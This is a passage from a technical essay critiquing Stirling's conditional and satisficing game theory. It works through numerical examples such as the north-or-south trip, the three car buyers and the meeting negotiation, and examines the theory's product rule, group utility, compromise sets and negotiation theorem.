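This A still puts south first in both rows, but its preference is weaker if B wants north. The result is more surprising if A starts at 0.4 for north. The reversed table then gives it 0.34 / 0.55 = 0.62 for north on the hypothesis that B wants north. So an A that leans south, and that had no influences in the original description, would now switch to north to match B.

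Suppose A's utility for north is 0.1 whatever B wants. In the reversed description, 0.1 times B's utility for north must then equal 0.085, which makes that utility 0.85. But 0.9 times the same utility must equal 0.315, which makes it 0.35. Both cannot be true, so framing invariance fails. It would hold only if B ignored A or A put its entire weight on one destination.

Stirling and Felin acknowledge that the principle fails in their own example if the manager is so intransigent that she would never consider the employee's opinion. They reply that the reversed description need only exist in principle, and that the requirement suits groups that want to coordinate or compromise. Archibald and colleagues likewise think the requirement is reasonable for artificial agents designed to cooperate. Hofmeyr and Ross interpret it as a willingness to take others' preferences into account, if only slightly.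 But deference to a boss who ignores subordinates is very common, and a theory in which influence runs one way ought to be able to describe it.

The theorem does not need this part of the principle. Its proof compares two ways of grouping three agents. In both, A influences B, and A and B influence C, so the direction of influence is never reversed. A theorist could therefore require only that regrouping makes no difference, and the product rule could still be derived, even for an intransigent manager.

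The reversed table would then be only the result of a calculation, not a description of what A would want. Probability theory treats reversals this way. Learning that a patient has a fever makes influenza more likely, though fever does not cause influenza. This solution conflicts with the argument of Hofmeyr and Ross, who use Bayes' rule to extract the influence that a board member has on the chair, and argue that this makes the ban on circular influence less restrictive. If the reversed numbers are only the result of a calculation, they are not evidence that the board member influences the chair.

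### What the utilities have to mean

Stirling justifies making utilities add up to 1 by arguing that rescaling them changes nothing. This argument fails for A's utilities, as it does for the deference weight. Multiplying A's utilities of 0.1 and 0.9 by 0.25 and adding 0.375 gives 0.4 and 0.6, and B gives way to A under the original utilities but not under the rescaled ones.

If A gives an outcome a utility of zero, every combination in which A wants that outcome has a concordant utility of zero, whatever B thinks of it. Adding a constant to A's utilities would remove this veto, so the utilities must have a fixed zero point. Setting zero at each agent's worst outcome would hide how strong some preferences are. If a trip had two possible destinations, A's utilities would always be 0 and 1, and a mild preference would count as much as a strong one.

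Combining the numbers also requires comparisons between persons. B's ex post utility adds a share of A's number to a share of B's, so a tenth of a unit must mean the same for both. The rule that each agent's numbers total 1 stipulates this by giving every agent one unit to divide among the outcomes, whether the agent cares a lot about the trip or hardly at all. Archibald and colleagues accept that their utilities need such comparisons, which they consider "both natural and desirable". An engineer can build them in by programming every agent to use the same scale, but a social scientist has no comparable way to put two people on one scale.

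Requiring utilities to sum to 1 also makes the result depend on how the modeller lists the outcomes. Suppose A gives north 0.25 and south 0.75, and B's ex post utilities are 0.475 for north and 0.525 for south, so B defers to A and ranks south first. Now suppose the modeller lists "south by train" and "south by car" separately, although neither agent cares about the difference. If each agent's number for south is split equally between the two, north still gets 0.475 but each southern option gets only 0.2625. If both southern options keep the old number and everything is rescaled to sum to 1, north gets 0.34 and each southern option gets 0.33. B now ranks north first in both cases. Probability should be divided when an event is split into parts, but utility shouldn't, because having two ways to travel south doesn't make going there less attractive.

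The calculation also treats A's utilities as if they were the probabilities of what A most wants. This would make sense if B were unsure about A, but here A's preference is known. By definition, each row of B's table describes what B prefers if A *most* wants a given outcome. If A assigns 0.4 to north and 0.6 to south, A most wants south. The row for south puts south first by 0.65 to 0.35, but B's ex post utilities put north first.

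A better interpretation is that each row describes how B responds when A is wholly committed to one outcome, while A's utilities measure how A's commitment is divided among the outcomes. This fits the 2008 paper's use of the word "commitment" and explains why a weak preference of A's affects B less than a strong one.

### A gap in Cox's theorem

The proof assumes that the associativity equation holds for all numbers x, y and z between 0 and 1, but the regrouping argument establishes it only for numbers that occur together in some group. In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, first published in 1999, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2011) showed that this gap can make Cox's theorem fail when there are finitely many possibilities.

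The counterexample has twelve points, weighted so that certain fractions recur. The fractions 3/5 and 5/11 occur together, as do 5/11 and 11/19, but all three never occur in a single chain. If F were associative, F(3/5, 5/19) would have to equal F(3/11, 11/19). Halpern shifted some of the weights slightly, so that the first value is (3 − δ)/19 and the second is 3/19, for a tiny positive δ. No associative F can fit these values, but a smooth, increasing one can. The example therefore meets the usual conditions on F, yet no rescaling turns its degrees of belief into probabilities.

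In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern later corrected one criticism, acknowledging that Cox had noticed the gap and explicitly assumed associativity for all numbers. Halpern thinks this assumption makes the theorem less persuasive, because associativity and smoothness are enough to make F a rescaled form of multiplication, without any further assumptions about belief.

The gap matters if the theorem is about a single group. The trip supplies four pairs of numbers and no triples, so regrouping does not apply to it. Stirling and Felin cover groups of two by adding a dummy agent with only one possible outcome, but this just applies the rule they have already derived for groups of three.

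It matters much less if F is one rule for all groups. A designer can write any numbers between 0 and 1 into three agents' tables, so every x, y and z occurs in some group. Halpern proves a corrected theorem for this case, in which one F applies to a family of finite domains that together contain triples arbitrarily close to any given triple. The theorem suits conditional preferences well because designers can choose the numbers freely. It does not constrain someone who wants one rule for families and another for company boards, and it does not cover agents whose preferences come in only a few grades, such as "mild" and "strong".

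Requiring F to be smooth also excludes a reasonable alternative, which Halpern cites from Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, in which F is the smaller of its two inputs. This rule is associative, and its output never falls when an input rises. For a group, it would mean that a combination of wishes is only as good as its least acceptable part, which many people would consider fair. The rule is not smooth where the inputs are equal, and its scores need not add up to 1, but neither fact makes it irrational.

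By 2018, Stirling and Tummolini no longer relied on Cox. They pointed to the similarity with Bayesian networks and argued that the product rule protects agents from "subjugation". An agent is subjugated if the group's score is always lower when the agent wants its own favourite than when it wants anything else. They compared this to a gambler accepting bets that lose whatever happens, and concluded that only the rules of probability can prevent subjugation.

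The product rule prevents subjugation here. A would be subjugated on the trip only if 0.315 were less than 0.085 and 0.585 were less than 0.015. But addition prevents it too, since 1.25 is more than 0.95 and 1.55 is more than 0.25. Both rules prevent it whenever B's utilities have the same total in every row, as they do here, because A's favourite then has the highest total score and cannot lose in every case. Avoiding subjugation is therefore no reason to multiply instead of adding. Ross and colleagues make a more modest claim in their 2024 article, where they introduce the product rule "by formal analogy" with Bayesian networks. An analogy is enough for an engineer who wants a workable rule, but experiments are needed to find out whether people's preferences combine this way.

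## From combined preferences to a decision

In the trip example, both agents end up preferring south to north, A by 0.90 to 0.10 and B by 0.60 to 0.40, so the choice is easy. The choice is harder when each agent controls only part of the outcome. In Stirling's example of three car buyers, one chooses the model, one the manufacturer and one the colour.

### Cutting 584 numbers to 20

The buyers need only 20 numbers instead of 584 because each ignores the features that do not matter to them. Stirling uses *sociation* to mean how much of the outcome enters an agent's table. An agent can limit it by ranking only some features of the outcome or by responding to only some of the features that another agent wants.

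The car buyers need both limits to get down to 20 numbers. Limiting only what they rank would leave 4 + 16 + 128 = 148, and limiting only what they respond to would leave 8 + 32 + 32 = 72.

The saving grows quickly with the size of the group. Suppose ten agents have two options each, and two of them influence a third. To specify its preferences in full, the third agent has to rank all 1,024 outcomes for each of 1,024 × 1,024 joint conjectures, which takes more than a billion numbers. It needs only eight numbers if it ranks just its own two options and responds only to what the two agents influencing it each want to do themselves.

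Stirling and Felin defend the full version by quoting the linguist F. R. Palmer, who wrote that complexity is no argument against a theory if it comes from the material and not from the theory. That defence is weak here. Few car buyers have 512 opinions about cars, so the complexity comes from the theory, which requires a separate ranking under every joint conjecture. The short version also has a drawback, because a colour buyer who ranks only colours cannot object to a sedan.

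### The group utility

For each combination, the next table gives the model buyer's utility and the manufacturer buyer's conditional utilities if the model buyer most wants that combination.

| Model buyer most wants | Model buyer's utility | Manufacturer buyer: domestic | Manufacturer buyer: foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| domestic convertible | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| foreign convertible | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
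| domestic sedan | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| foreign sedan | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The colour buyer responds to one wish of each of the others. (The heading of this table in Stirling's article attributes both wishes to the model buyer, but his formula takes the manufacturer from the manufacturer buyer.)

| Model buyer wants | Manufacturer buyer wants | Colour buyer: red | Colour buyer: green |
|---|---|---|---|
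| convertible | domestic | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| convertible | foreign | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| sedan | domestic | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| sedan | foreign | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The chain rule turns these numbers into a concordant utility, but the conjectures that it scores can include features that their holders do not control. The model buyer may want a foreign convertible, yet chooses only the model. Stirling therefore keeps each agent's conjecture about its own action and adds up the scores over everything else. The result is the *group utility*, a score for each joint action, which here means a score for each car:

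w(m, f, c) = Σₖ u₁(m, k) · u₂(f | m, k) · u₃(c | m, f)

Here m is the model, f the manufacturer and c the colour, and k runs over the manufacturers that the model buyer might want. For a green domestic convertible, the model buyer wants either a domestic or a foreign convertible, so the sum has two terms:

0.1 × 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.027 + 0.180 = 0.207

For a green foreign convertible it is

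0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.049 + 0.140 = 0.189.

The same calculation for the other six cars completes the table.

| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| domestic convertible | 0.023 | 0.207 |
| foreign convertible | 0.081 | 0.189 |
| domestic sedan | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| foreign sedan | 0.192 | 0.048 |

The green domestic convertible has the highest score, which is odd because a domestic convertible is the model buyer's least preferred combination. Most of its score, 0.180 out of 0.207, comes from the case where the model buyer wants a *foreign* convertible. That wish affects how the manufacturer buyer responds, but the sum then discards it because the model buyer does not choose the manufacturer.

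The colour buyer causes the rest of the oddity. If we ignore colour, the foreign convertible leads the domestic one by 0.27 to 0.23. The domestic one overtakes it only because the colour buyer gives green 0.9 with a domestic convertible and 0.7 with a foreign one. These numbers come from different rows of the colour buyer's table, and under Stirling's definition only comparisons within a row express a preference. The 0.9 means that the colour buyer much prefers green to red if the others want a domestic convertible, but it doesn't imply that the colour buyer would like them to want one.

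Indifference can also count against a car. Domestic sedans have a total of 0.26, more than domestic convertibles, but the colour buyer likes red and green sedans equally, so each colour gets only 0.130.

### Security levels and the compromise set

An agent's *individual utility* for one of its own actions is the total group utility of all the joint actions that include it. The model buyer's individual utility is 0.5 for each of the two models. The manufacturer buyer's individual utilities are 0.49 for domestic and 0.51 for foreign, and the colour buyer's are 0.574 for green and 0.426 for red. Stirling calls a joint action a *consensus* choice if it has the highest group utility and also gives every agent its highest individual utility. The car buyers have no consensus choice, because the joint action with the highest group utility includes a domestic car, but the manufacturer buyer's individual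 utility is higher for a foreign one.

In that case the agents negotiate. An agent's *security level* is the most utility it can guarantee itself whatever the others do, and its *negotiation set* contains its own actions whose individual utility is at least that high. The group's security level is the lowest individual level divided by the number of agents. Stirling relates this to John Rawls's principles of justice, which he interprets to mean that a society cannot be better off than its least advantaged member. The group's negotiation set contains every joint action whose group utility is at least the group's security level.

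A joint action belongs to the *compromise set* if it is in the group's negotiation set and each agent's part in it is in that agent's own negotiation set. If several joint actions qualify, Stirling suggests the one with the highest group utility. If none qualifies, the agents can lower the group's security level, or their own, in small steps. Stirling calls a group "dysfunctional" if it still has no compromise after the largest reduction it can accept.

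Stirling gives the resulting sets for the car buyers but not the security levels. Two of these levels follow from the tables, because the utilities of the manufacturer buyer and the colour buyer depend only on their own choices. These buyers can guarantee themselves 0.51 and 0.574 respectively. The model buyer's level is less clear. Stirling and Felin define security levels with ex post utilities, by which a convertible guarantees the model buyer 0.1 and a sedan guarantees 0.2. That makes the model buyer's level 0.2 and the group's level 0.2/3 = 0.067. Six of the eight cars reach the group's level, but Stirling lists only three: the green domestic convertible, the green foreign convertible and the red foreign sedan. His list fits a level of 0.5 for the model buyer, which is the individual utility of either model and would put the group's level at 0.167.

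On both readings, the compromise set contains only the green foreign convertible, at 0.189. The manufacturer buyer accepts only foreign cars and the colour buyer accepts only green ones, which leaves a convertible and a sedan. The sedan's 0.048 is too low for the group. The green domestic convertible scores higher than both cars, but the manufacturer buyer rejects it because 0.49 is less than 0.51.

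The compromise set allows little compromise. Any agent that ranks only its own options can guarantee itself its favourite, so its security level equals its highest individual utility. It therefore rejects every other option, even one whose utility is only 0.02 lower. If all the agents are like this and none has a tie for first place, the compromise set is either empty or contains only the joint action made up of everyone's favourites.

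The model buyer, who cares about two features of the car, gets much weaker protection. The individual utility of 0.5 for convertibles is a total for two kinds of car (0.1 + 0.4), whereas the security level of 0.2 is the utility of one kind. Convertibles therefore pass the test, although a domestic convertible would be worth only 0.1 to the model buyer. A small change to the tables produces a counterexample to Stirling and Felin's claim that everything in the compromise set gives each agent at least its security level. Suppose the manufacturer buyer gives domestic cars 0.6 instead of 0.3 if the model buyer wants a domestic convertible. The manufacturer buyer's individual utility for domestic cars then rises from 0.49 to 0.52. The green domestic convertible, now with a group utility of 0.234, enters the compromise set and even becomes a consensus choice. So when the manufacturer buyer defers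 more to the model buyer, the group switches from the model buyer's favourite combination to the one the model buyer likes least.

The group's security level is also flawed, because it can exclude every joint action even when the agents' preferences do not conflict. Suppose four agents have no influence on each other, and each cares only about its own choice between two options, with a utility of 0.6 for one and 0.4 for the other. All four can have their favourites, and that result has the highest group utility, 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.13. The group's security level is 0.6/4 = 0.15, so the compromise set is empty. Group utilities sum to 1 over all joint actions, and each additional agent doubles the number of joint actions, so group utilities shrink much faster than the security level, which is only divided by the number of agents. The agents can lower the level until some joint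 action qualifies, but then the original level has not helped them choose.

### The objection that this is ordinary game theory

Ex post utilities can be used in any standard game, so an orthodox theorist can use conditional game theory to work out the payoffs and then apply ordinary game theory. Stirling and Felin grant that this would be the division of labour Friedman recommended to economists. Lerique's *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* (2022), written from the perspective of cognitive science, describes the theory in the same two steps. An agent's preferences first change in response to those of influential agents, and then the agents choose.

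Hofmeyr and Ross provide a good example in their treatment of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player has one number for willingness to cooperate and another for willingness to exploit. The first player's preferences are categorical, with 0.6 for cooperation and 0.3 for exploitation. The second has 0.3 and 0.6, and so would be an exploiter if left alone, but responds to the first. If the first player most wants both to cooperate, so does the second, and likewise if the first most wants both to defect. In the remaining cases the second player follows its own two numbers. Their formulas give these ex post utilities, with the first player's in front:

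| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 0.60, 0.69 | 0, 0.18 |
| **First defects** | 0.30, 0 | 0.10, 0.13 |

The second player would now get only 0.18 by exploiting a cooperative partner, compared with 0.69 by cooperating. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, though mutual defection still is too. This makes it an Assurance game, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents one as Binmore's model of robbers who care enough about their team. Hofmeyr and Ross acknowledge that an Assurance game would be the right unconditional description of what the players do. In this example, the conditional preferences explain where the payoffs come from, but the ordinary theory could have taken those payoffs as given.

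Stirling and Felin reply that the ordinary theory has no counterpart to the group utility. Game theorists have usually avoided the idea of a group preference. Martin Shubik wrote in 1982 that it may make sense to say a group "chooses" something, but is less likely to make sense to say it "wants" something. Stirling and Felin think this caution is much less warranted once the members' preferences are linked.

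Stirling and Tummolini are right that the group utility contains information that the individual utilities don't. Multiplying the buyers' individual utilities gives 0.5 × 0.51 × 0.574 = 0.146 for a green foreign convertible, and the same for a green foreign sedan. The group utility is 0.189 for the convertible and 0.048 for the sedan. The difference comes mainly from the colour buyer, who prefers green if the others want a foreign convertible and red if they want a foreign sedan. Three separate lists of individual utilities cannot show this, just as the percentages of people who smoke and who drink do not show how many do both. Stirling and Tummolini use the gap between the group utility and the product of the individual utilities to measure how much the agents depend on each other.

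But extra information doesn't always change the decision. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, the group utility is 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.31 for mutual defection. An orthodox theorist would also expect players to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, because both get more from it.

The car buyers can also decide without the group utility, by treating their ex post utilities as payoffs in an ordinary game. A foreign car is better for the manufacturer buyer whatever the others do, and green is better for the colour buyer. If the car is foreign, the model buyer prefers a convertible by 0.4 to 0.2. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore the green foreign convertible, which is also the only car in the compromise set. With the altered tables, in which the manufacturer buyer is more obliging, the two methods give different results. The only equilibrium is then a green domestic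 sedan, worth 0.3 to the model buyer, while the group utility is highest for a green domestic convertible, worth 0.1 to the model buyer. The other two buyers have the same ex post utilities for both cars, so following the group utility would make the model buyer worse off without benefiting anyone.

A group utility could be more useful in a game with several equilibria that the players rank differently, since the concept of equilibrium does not determine which one to choose. The players would still need a reason to care about the group utility.

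### Who has reason to act on it

Stirling and Felin do not claim that the group is an agent, since only its members can act. According to Hofmeyr and Ross, Stirling and Felin treat group utility as a metric of how the members' choices affect the group. A metric gives someone a reason to act only if that person wants the score to be high.

It is not obvious that the members should want this. Stirling and Felin describe ex post utilities as "enlightened self-interest", because these utilities already reflect how much each agent responds to the others. A member who gave the group utility extra weight would count the same influence twice. For the original car buyers, switching from the green foreign convertible to the green domestic one would raise the group utility from 0.189 to 0.207. But it would reduce the model buyer's ex post utility from 0.4 to 0.1 and the manufacturer buyer's from 0.51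 to 0.49, and leave the colour buyer's unchanged, so no buyer has a reason of their own to propose it.

Agents who negotiate a compromise may also be tempted to break it. Hofmeyr and Ross point out that in a noncooperative game, commitment devices such as enforceable contracts would have to protect the compromise. They take this need as a sign that the members have not formed a team, but add that people may come to identify with the new institutions over time. They therefore claim conditional game theory as a model of team agency only for consensus choices.

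Members who reason as a team do have a reason to do what is best for the group, but they would have to be convinced that the group utility measures this. In 2011 Stirling called it a "social welfare function", which is hard to accept when its highest value goes to a car that is worse than another car for two of the three buyers and no better for the third. Stirling and Tummolini instead call it "social utility" and say that it measures how well the individual actions fit together, not how much anyone benefits. They borrow the idea from Vilfredo Pareto, who distinguished the greatest utility *for* a community, which depends on what its members get, from the greatest utility *of* a community considered as a unit.

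This interpretation makes the car example less paradoxical, since three people can coordinate well on a purchase that suits none of them best. It also weakens the case for choosing the highest-scoring option. Stirling and Tummolini themselves observe that a football team's organisation is useless if the players do not try to score goals, and that coordination without individual performance is "unproductive".

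An engineer who builds all the agents is in the best position to use a group utility, because artificial agents need no reason to act beyond their programming. The engineer can program each one to do its part in the joint action with the highest score, or in the best member of the compromise set. The engineer also needs evidence that high scores go with good results for the system, which the tables alone cannot provide. If a simulation keeps producing domestic convertibles that the model buyer does not want, the engineer can change the tables or let the other agents rank whole cars, though ranking whole cars requires more numbers.

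## A version with limits on how far an agent gives way

The compromise set comes from satisficing game theory, the earlier version of Stirling's approach. In that theory, an agent protects itself with a threshold it chooses, rather than a security level. The threshold is the multiple of an option's costs that the benefits must reach. An accommodating agent can lower its threshold, and it can decide beforehand how far it is willing to lower it.

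### From avoiding error to avoiding failure

The rule comes from Isaac Levi's theory of inquiry. In *Degrees of Belief*, Levi describes an inquirer as choosing among potential answers to a question, all of which the inquirer considers seriously possible. An inquirer who rules out nothing can never be wrong but learns nothing, so avoiding error conflicts with gaining information.

Archibald and colleagues turn this conflict into a formula. Let A be the set of answers that the inquirer keeps. Avoiding error is worth 1 if A contains the true answer and 0 if it does not. Rejecting an answer also has some value, because it narrows the question. The inquirer divides one unit of this value among the answers, giving p_R(u) to answer u. If p_S(u) is the probability that u is true and α is the weight on avoiding error, the expected value of keeping A is

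α · Σ p_S(u) + (1 − α) · (1 − Σ p_R(u)),

where both sums run over the answers in A. Dividing by α and dropping the constant leaves

Σ [p_S(u) − q · p_R(u)], with q = (1 − α)/α.

Each answer contributes its own term to this sum, so the best set keeps every answer whose term is not negative. The inquirer therefore keeps u if p_S(u) ≥ q · p_R(u). Archibald and colleagues require α to be at least one half, so that no wrong result is worth more than a right one, and this puts q between 0 and 1. (A sentence in their article reverses the meaning of the extreme values of α, but in the formula α = 1 means that only avoiding error counts.)

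In one example, someone with a stomach complaint considers indigestion, food poisoning and an ulcer, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The values of rejecting them are 0.625, 0.3125 and 0.0625. The ulcer's is lowest because an ulcer would be the most important thing to know about. With q = 1, the inquirer keeps indigestion and the ulcer and rejects food poisoning, although it is as probable as the ulcer.

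When an agent chooses between actions, success replaces truth, and saving resources replaces gaining information. The *selectability* of an option, p_S(u), measures how well it avoids failure. Its *rejectability*, p_R(u), measures how much it takes in money, energy, risk or anything else the agent would like to save. Each function sums to 1 over all options, and an option is acceptable, or "satisficing", if its selectability is at least q times its rejectability.

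Archibald and colleagues call q the *index of caution*. The name is confusing because an agent with a higher q rejects more options, including some that might have succeeded. In *Satisficing Equilibria*, Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002) call the same number "boldness", which fits better.

The word "satisficing" comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for a search that stops at the first option to reach a set aspiration level. Stirling and colleagues object that it is hard to choose a sensible level without first finding out what is possible, which is the work that the search was supposed to avoid. Their own rule compares each option's benefits with its costs and needs no such level. (The word has other uses too: in *Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024), each player simply picks one of its best few responses.)

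### Five vehicles

Archibald and colleagues illustrate the rule with a buyer who scores five vehicles from 1 to 5 on performance, reliability and affordability. Performance and reliability together determine selectability, and affordability, reversed to measure cost, determines rejectability. A vehicle is acceptable if its selectability divided by its rejectability is at least q.

| Vehicle | Performance | Reliability | Affordability | Selectability | Rejectability | Ratio |
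|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.133 | 0.067 | 2.00 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.267 | 0.333 | 0.80 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 1.50 |
| D | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 1.00 |
| E | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.267 | 0.75 |

With q = 1, the buyer accepts A, C and D, and can then drop D because C offers the same benefit for less. A buyer who added up the three scores would choose C, with a total of 10, and would rate A and B equally, with 9 each. The satisficing rule accepts A but rejects B, because A is cheap for what it offers and B is not. It accepts both A and C, so the buyer needs another reason to pick one.

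Stirling and Moon call this kind of comparison intrinsic, meaning that the agent judges each option only by that option's own qualities. But the scores have to add up to 1, so they depend on what else is available. Suppose a dealer adds a sixth vehicle that is as good as C and three times as expensive as B. It accounts for half of the total cost, so the rejectability of every other vehicle falls by half, while their selectability falls by only a sixth. B's ratio rises to 1.33 and E's to 1.25, so the buyer now accepts both, even though the buyer would reject the new vehicle.

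Because selectability and rejectability each total 1 across the options, at least one option always passes when q is 1 or less. If every option failed, each would have a selectability below q times its rejectability, and adding up over all the options would give 1 < q. Stirling and colleagues hope that an agent which finds nothing good enough will take this as a sign to look for more options. An agent with q ≤ 1 never gets that sign, even if all its options are bad.

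### Costs that depend on what others want

With several agents, each one has two "selves" in the theory, one that considers only benefits and one that considers only costs. Either self can respond to the selves of other agents. Archibald and colleagues, for example, draw a three-agent network in which the second agent's benefits influence the costs of the first and the third. The product rule combines the tables into one function, and adding up its scores gives a selectability and a rejectability for each joint action and for each agent's own options.

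The trip north or south can show how this produces deference. Suppose B's selectability is 0.7 for north and 0.3 for south, whatever A wants. B's rejectability does depend on what A wants, because B dislikes taking a companion somewhere they don't want to go. If A wants north, B's rejectability is 0.3 for north and 0.7 for south. If A wants south, it is 0.8 for north and 0.2 for south. If A's selectability is 0.1 for north and 0.9 for south, B's overall rejectability for north is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.75, which leaves 0.25 for south. At q = 1, B rejects north (0.7 against 0.75) and accepts south (0.3 against 0.25). B would still benefit more from going north, but A's preference for south raises north's rejectability enough that B rejects it.

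Benefits can also depend on costs, as in Stirling and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the benefit is a short sentence for oneself and the cost is a long total sentence for the pair. The pair assigns a share s of the cost (the "dissociation index") to both refusing to confess and a share v (the "vulnerability index") to both confessing, and it divides the rest equally between the two mixed outcomes. If the pair puts all the cost on both confessing, it selects both refusing. Otherwise, it selects both confessing. The joint selectability is then v for both refusing and 1 − v for both confessing.

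At q = 1, the pair accepts mutual refusal if v ≥ s and mutual confession if v ≤ 1/2. A robber judging only its own options accepts refusing if v ≥ (1 + s)/3. With s = 0.2, the pair accepts either outcome at both v = 0.45 and v = 0.35, but each robber judging alone refuses at 0.45 and confesses at 0.35. The result doesn't depend on the length of the prison sentences. It depends only on v and s, which describe how inclined the robbers are to cooperate, so it explains little about why they would.

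### The negotiation theorem

Stirling (2011), in *Satisficing*, a chapter of the later book on conditional games, argues that optimising is an individual concept and that a group can optimise only by acting as if it were one individual. Accepting every option that is good enough avoids this problem, because several agents can each accept several options and then look for one that suits them all. The negotiation theorem guarantees a minimum of common ground:

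*If an option is acceptable to one agent, it belongs to at least one combination that is acceptable to the group, provided that the group's q is no higher than the agent's.*

An example from Stirling and colleagues, with two agents who have two options each, shows how the theorem works. We can imagine that the first agent chooses the day of a meeting and the second chooses whether to hold it in the office or online.

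| Combination | Joint selectability | Joint rejectability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, office | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Monday, online | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.33 |
| Thursday, office | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| Thursday, online | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The first agent's selectability for Monday is the sum of the two Monday rows, 0.28 + 0.40 = 0.68, and its rejectability for Monday is 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60, so Monday is acceptable to the first agent at q = 1.

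The proof starts by supposing that the theorem is false, so that no combination with Monday is acceptable to the group.

1. In each Monday row, the joint selectability would then be less than q times the joint rejectability.
2. Adding up the Monday rows, the total selectability would be less than q times the total rejectability.
3. These totals are the first agent's own scores for Monday, so Monday would not be acceptable to the first agent.

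But it is acceptable, so at least one Monday row must pass. In this example the online meeting does, with a ratio of 1.33. If the group's q is lower than the agent's, the group's test is easier to pass, so the conclusion still holds.

According to Stirling and colleagues, the theorem gives everyone "a seat at the negotiating table". It does not guarantee an agreement, because the other agent may not accept its part of the combination. At q = 1, the second agent accepts only the office, since its ratio is 0.58/0.50 = 1.16 for the office and 0.42/0.50 = 0.84 for online. The first agent accepts only Monday. Their individual choices lead to a Monday meeting in the office, which is one of the two combinations that the group rejects.

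### Lowering the threshold

The two agents can resolve this impasse by lowering q. Stirling and colleagues lower it for everyone at once. At q = 0.933, a Monday meeting in the office becomes acceptable to the group, and since each agent already accepts its own part, they have an agreement. Stirling and colleagues take how far q is below 1 to measure how much compromise the situation requires.

In Archibald and colleagues' version, each agent has its own q, and so does the group, so there are other ways to agree. If only the second agent lowers its q, to 0.84, it accepts an online meeting, and the group already accepts meeting online on Monday. If only the first agent lowers its q, to 0.80, it accepts Thursday, and the group already accepts Thursday in the office. The theory does not specify which agent should lower its q first, although this determines which meeting takes place. It also does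 not specify who controls the group's q, and changing that can produce an agreement here without either agent lowering its own.

Stirling and Moon note that some value of q always produces an agreement. This is a weak guarantee, because at q = 0 every agent accepts everything. Whether an agreement respects the agents' interests depends on how far q had to fall. Each agent can therefore set a floor below which it will not lower its q. If both agents in the example have a floor of 0.9, neither will accept the other's alternative, and they can agree only if the group's q falls. If the group's q has a floor of 0.95, they cannot agree. Archibald and colleagues add that part of a larger group may still be able to break away and continue negotiating.

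A floor limits concessions in a way that a deference weight above one half cannot. An agent with a floor of 0.9 never accepts an option if its share of the benefits would be less than nine tenths of its share of the costs. A designer can use a floor to build an agent that gives way on most things but refuses a few.

However, the limit may not protect an agent whose costs depend on what the other agent wants. On the trip, B accepts south at q = 1, so a floor of 0.9 would not stop it from giving way. A's wish has changed B's costs, and the test compares benefits with the changed costs. If a designer wants B to refuse an option whatever A wants, B's costs for that option must stay high in every case.

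### No member who must always lose

Archibald and colleagues' fourth axiom, *social coherence*, rules out the subjugation that Stirling and Tummolini later invoked to defend the product rule. It requires that if a member prefers x to y, the others have at least one option z for which the group ranks x with z at least as high as y with z.

The theory satisfies this axiom for the same reason the negotiation theorem holds. A member's utility for x is a sum of group scores, so if x scores lower than y in every combination, x cannot have the higher total.

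Archibald and colleagues had already compared subjugation to a gambler's certain loss, known as a Dutch book. Stirling and Felin (2016), in *Satisficing, preferences, and social interaction*, make the comparison exact with two lottery tickets. Suppose a gambler considers one outcome more likely than any other, but considers every combination that includes it less likely than the corresponding combinations without it. The first belief leads the gambler to pay more than 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the outcome occurs, and the second leads the gambler to pay more than 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does not. Exactly one ticket wins, so the gambler spends more than a dollar in total and gets only a dollar back.

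The figure of 50 cents is correct only if there are two possible outcomes. With four, the most likely outcome might have a probability of only 0.4. But the argument still works if the gambler's degrees of belief about each question add up to 1. Then the first ticket is worth more than 25 cents to the gambler and the second more than 75, so together they are again worth more than a dollar.

The two failures have the same mathematics, but they are not equally irrational. The gambler holds both beliefs and loses money by their own standards. In a group, one ranking belongs to the member and the other to the group, so the two can conflict without anyone being inconsistent. A society that always overrules one member may be unjust, but its preferences can still be consistent.

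Always overruling one member may not even be unjust. Archibald and colleagues give the example of the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of some money. If the first player wants to offer as little as possible but an outside rule makes the group always favour a fair offer, the group always overrules the first player, which violates social coherence. The axiom therefore protects a greedy member from a fairness rule as well as a weak member from a majority.

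The axiom also offers the weak member very little. Archibald and colleagues describe it as a weak form of equity that allows a member to get its way but doesn't guarantee it. The axiom is satisfied if the others have one possible response that favours the weak member, even if they would never choose it.

### Searching a graph together

Archibald and colleagues tested lowering q in a simulation. A team of agents had to visit every node of a graph, a network of points joined by lines, while staying in radio contact. Each agent had a map and could communicate only within a fixed radius, but agents could relay messages for each other. At each node, an agent could stay or move to a neighbouring one.

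An agent gave unvisited nodes five times the selectability of visited ones. If no unvisited node was within one move, it favoured moves towards the nearest one. Rejectability rose steeply for moves that took the agent too far from its nearest teammate. For the group, selectability increased with how many new nodes and how many different nodes a joint move would reach. Any joint move that broke contact was unacceptable to the group. If no joint move was acceptable to the group and to every agent, the agents lowered their individual q values in steps until one was.

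For the main test, Archibald and colleagues generated ten graphs, each with 100 randomly placed nodes, and joined each node to its four nearest neighbours. They compared the teams with a single searcher that used a much slower method, trying out whole tours from every possible starting node with 30 minutes of computing time for each. This searcher could choose where to start and didn't have to stay in contact with anyone. Efficiency is its total number of visits, or its total distance, divided by the team's total.

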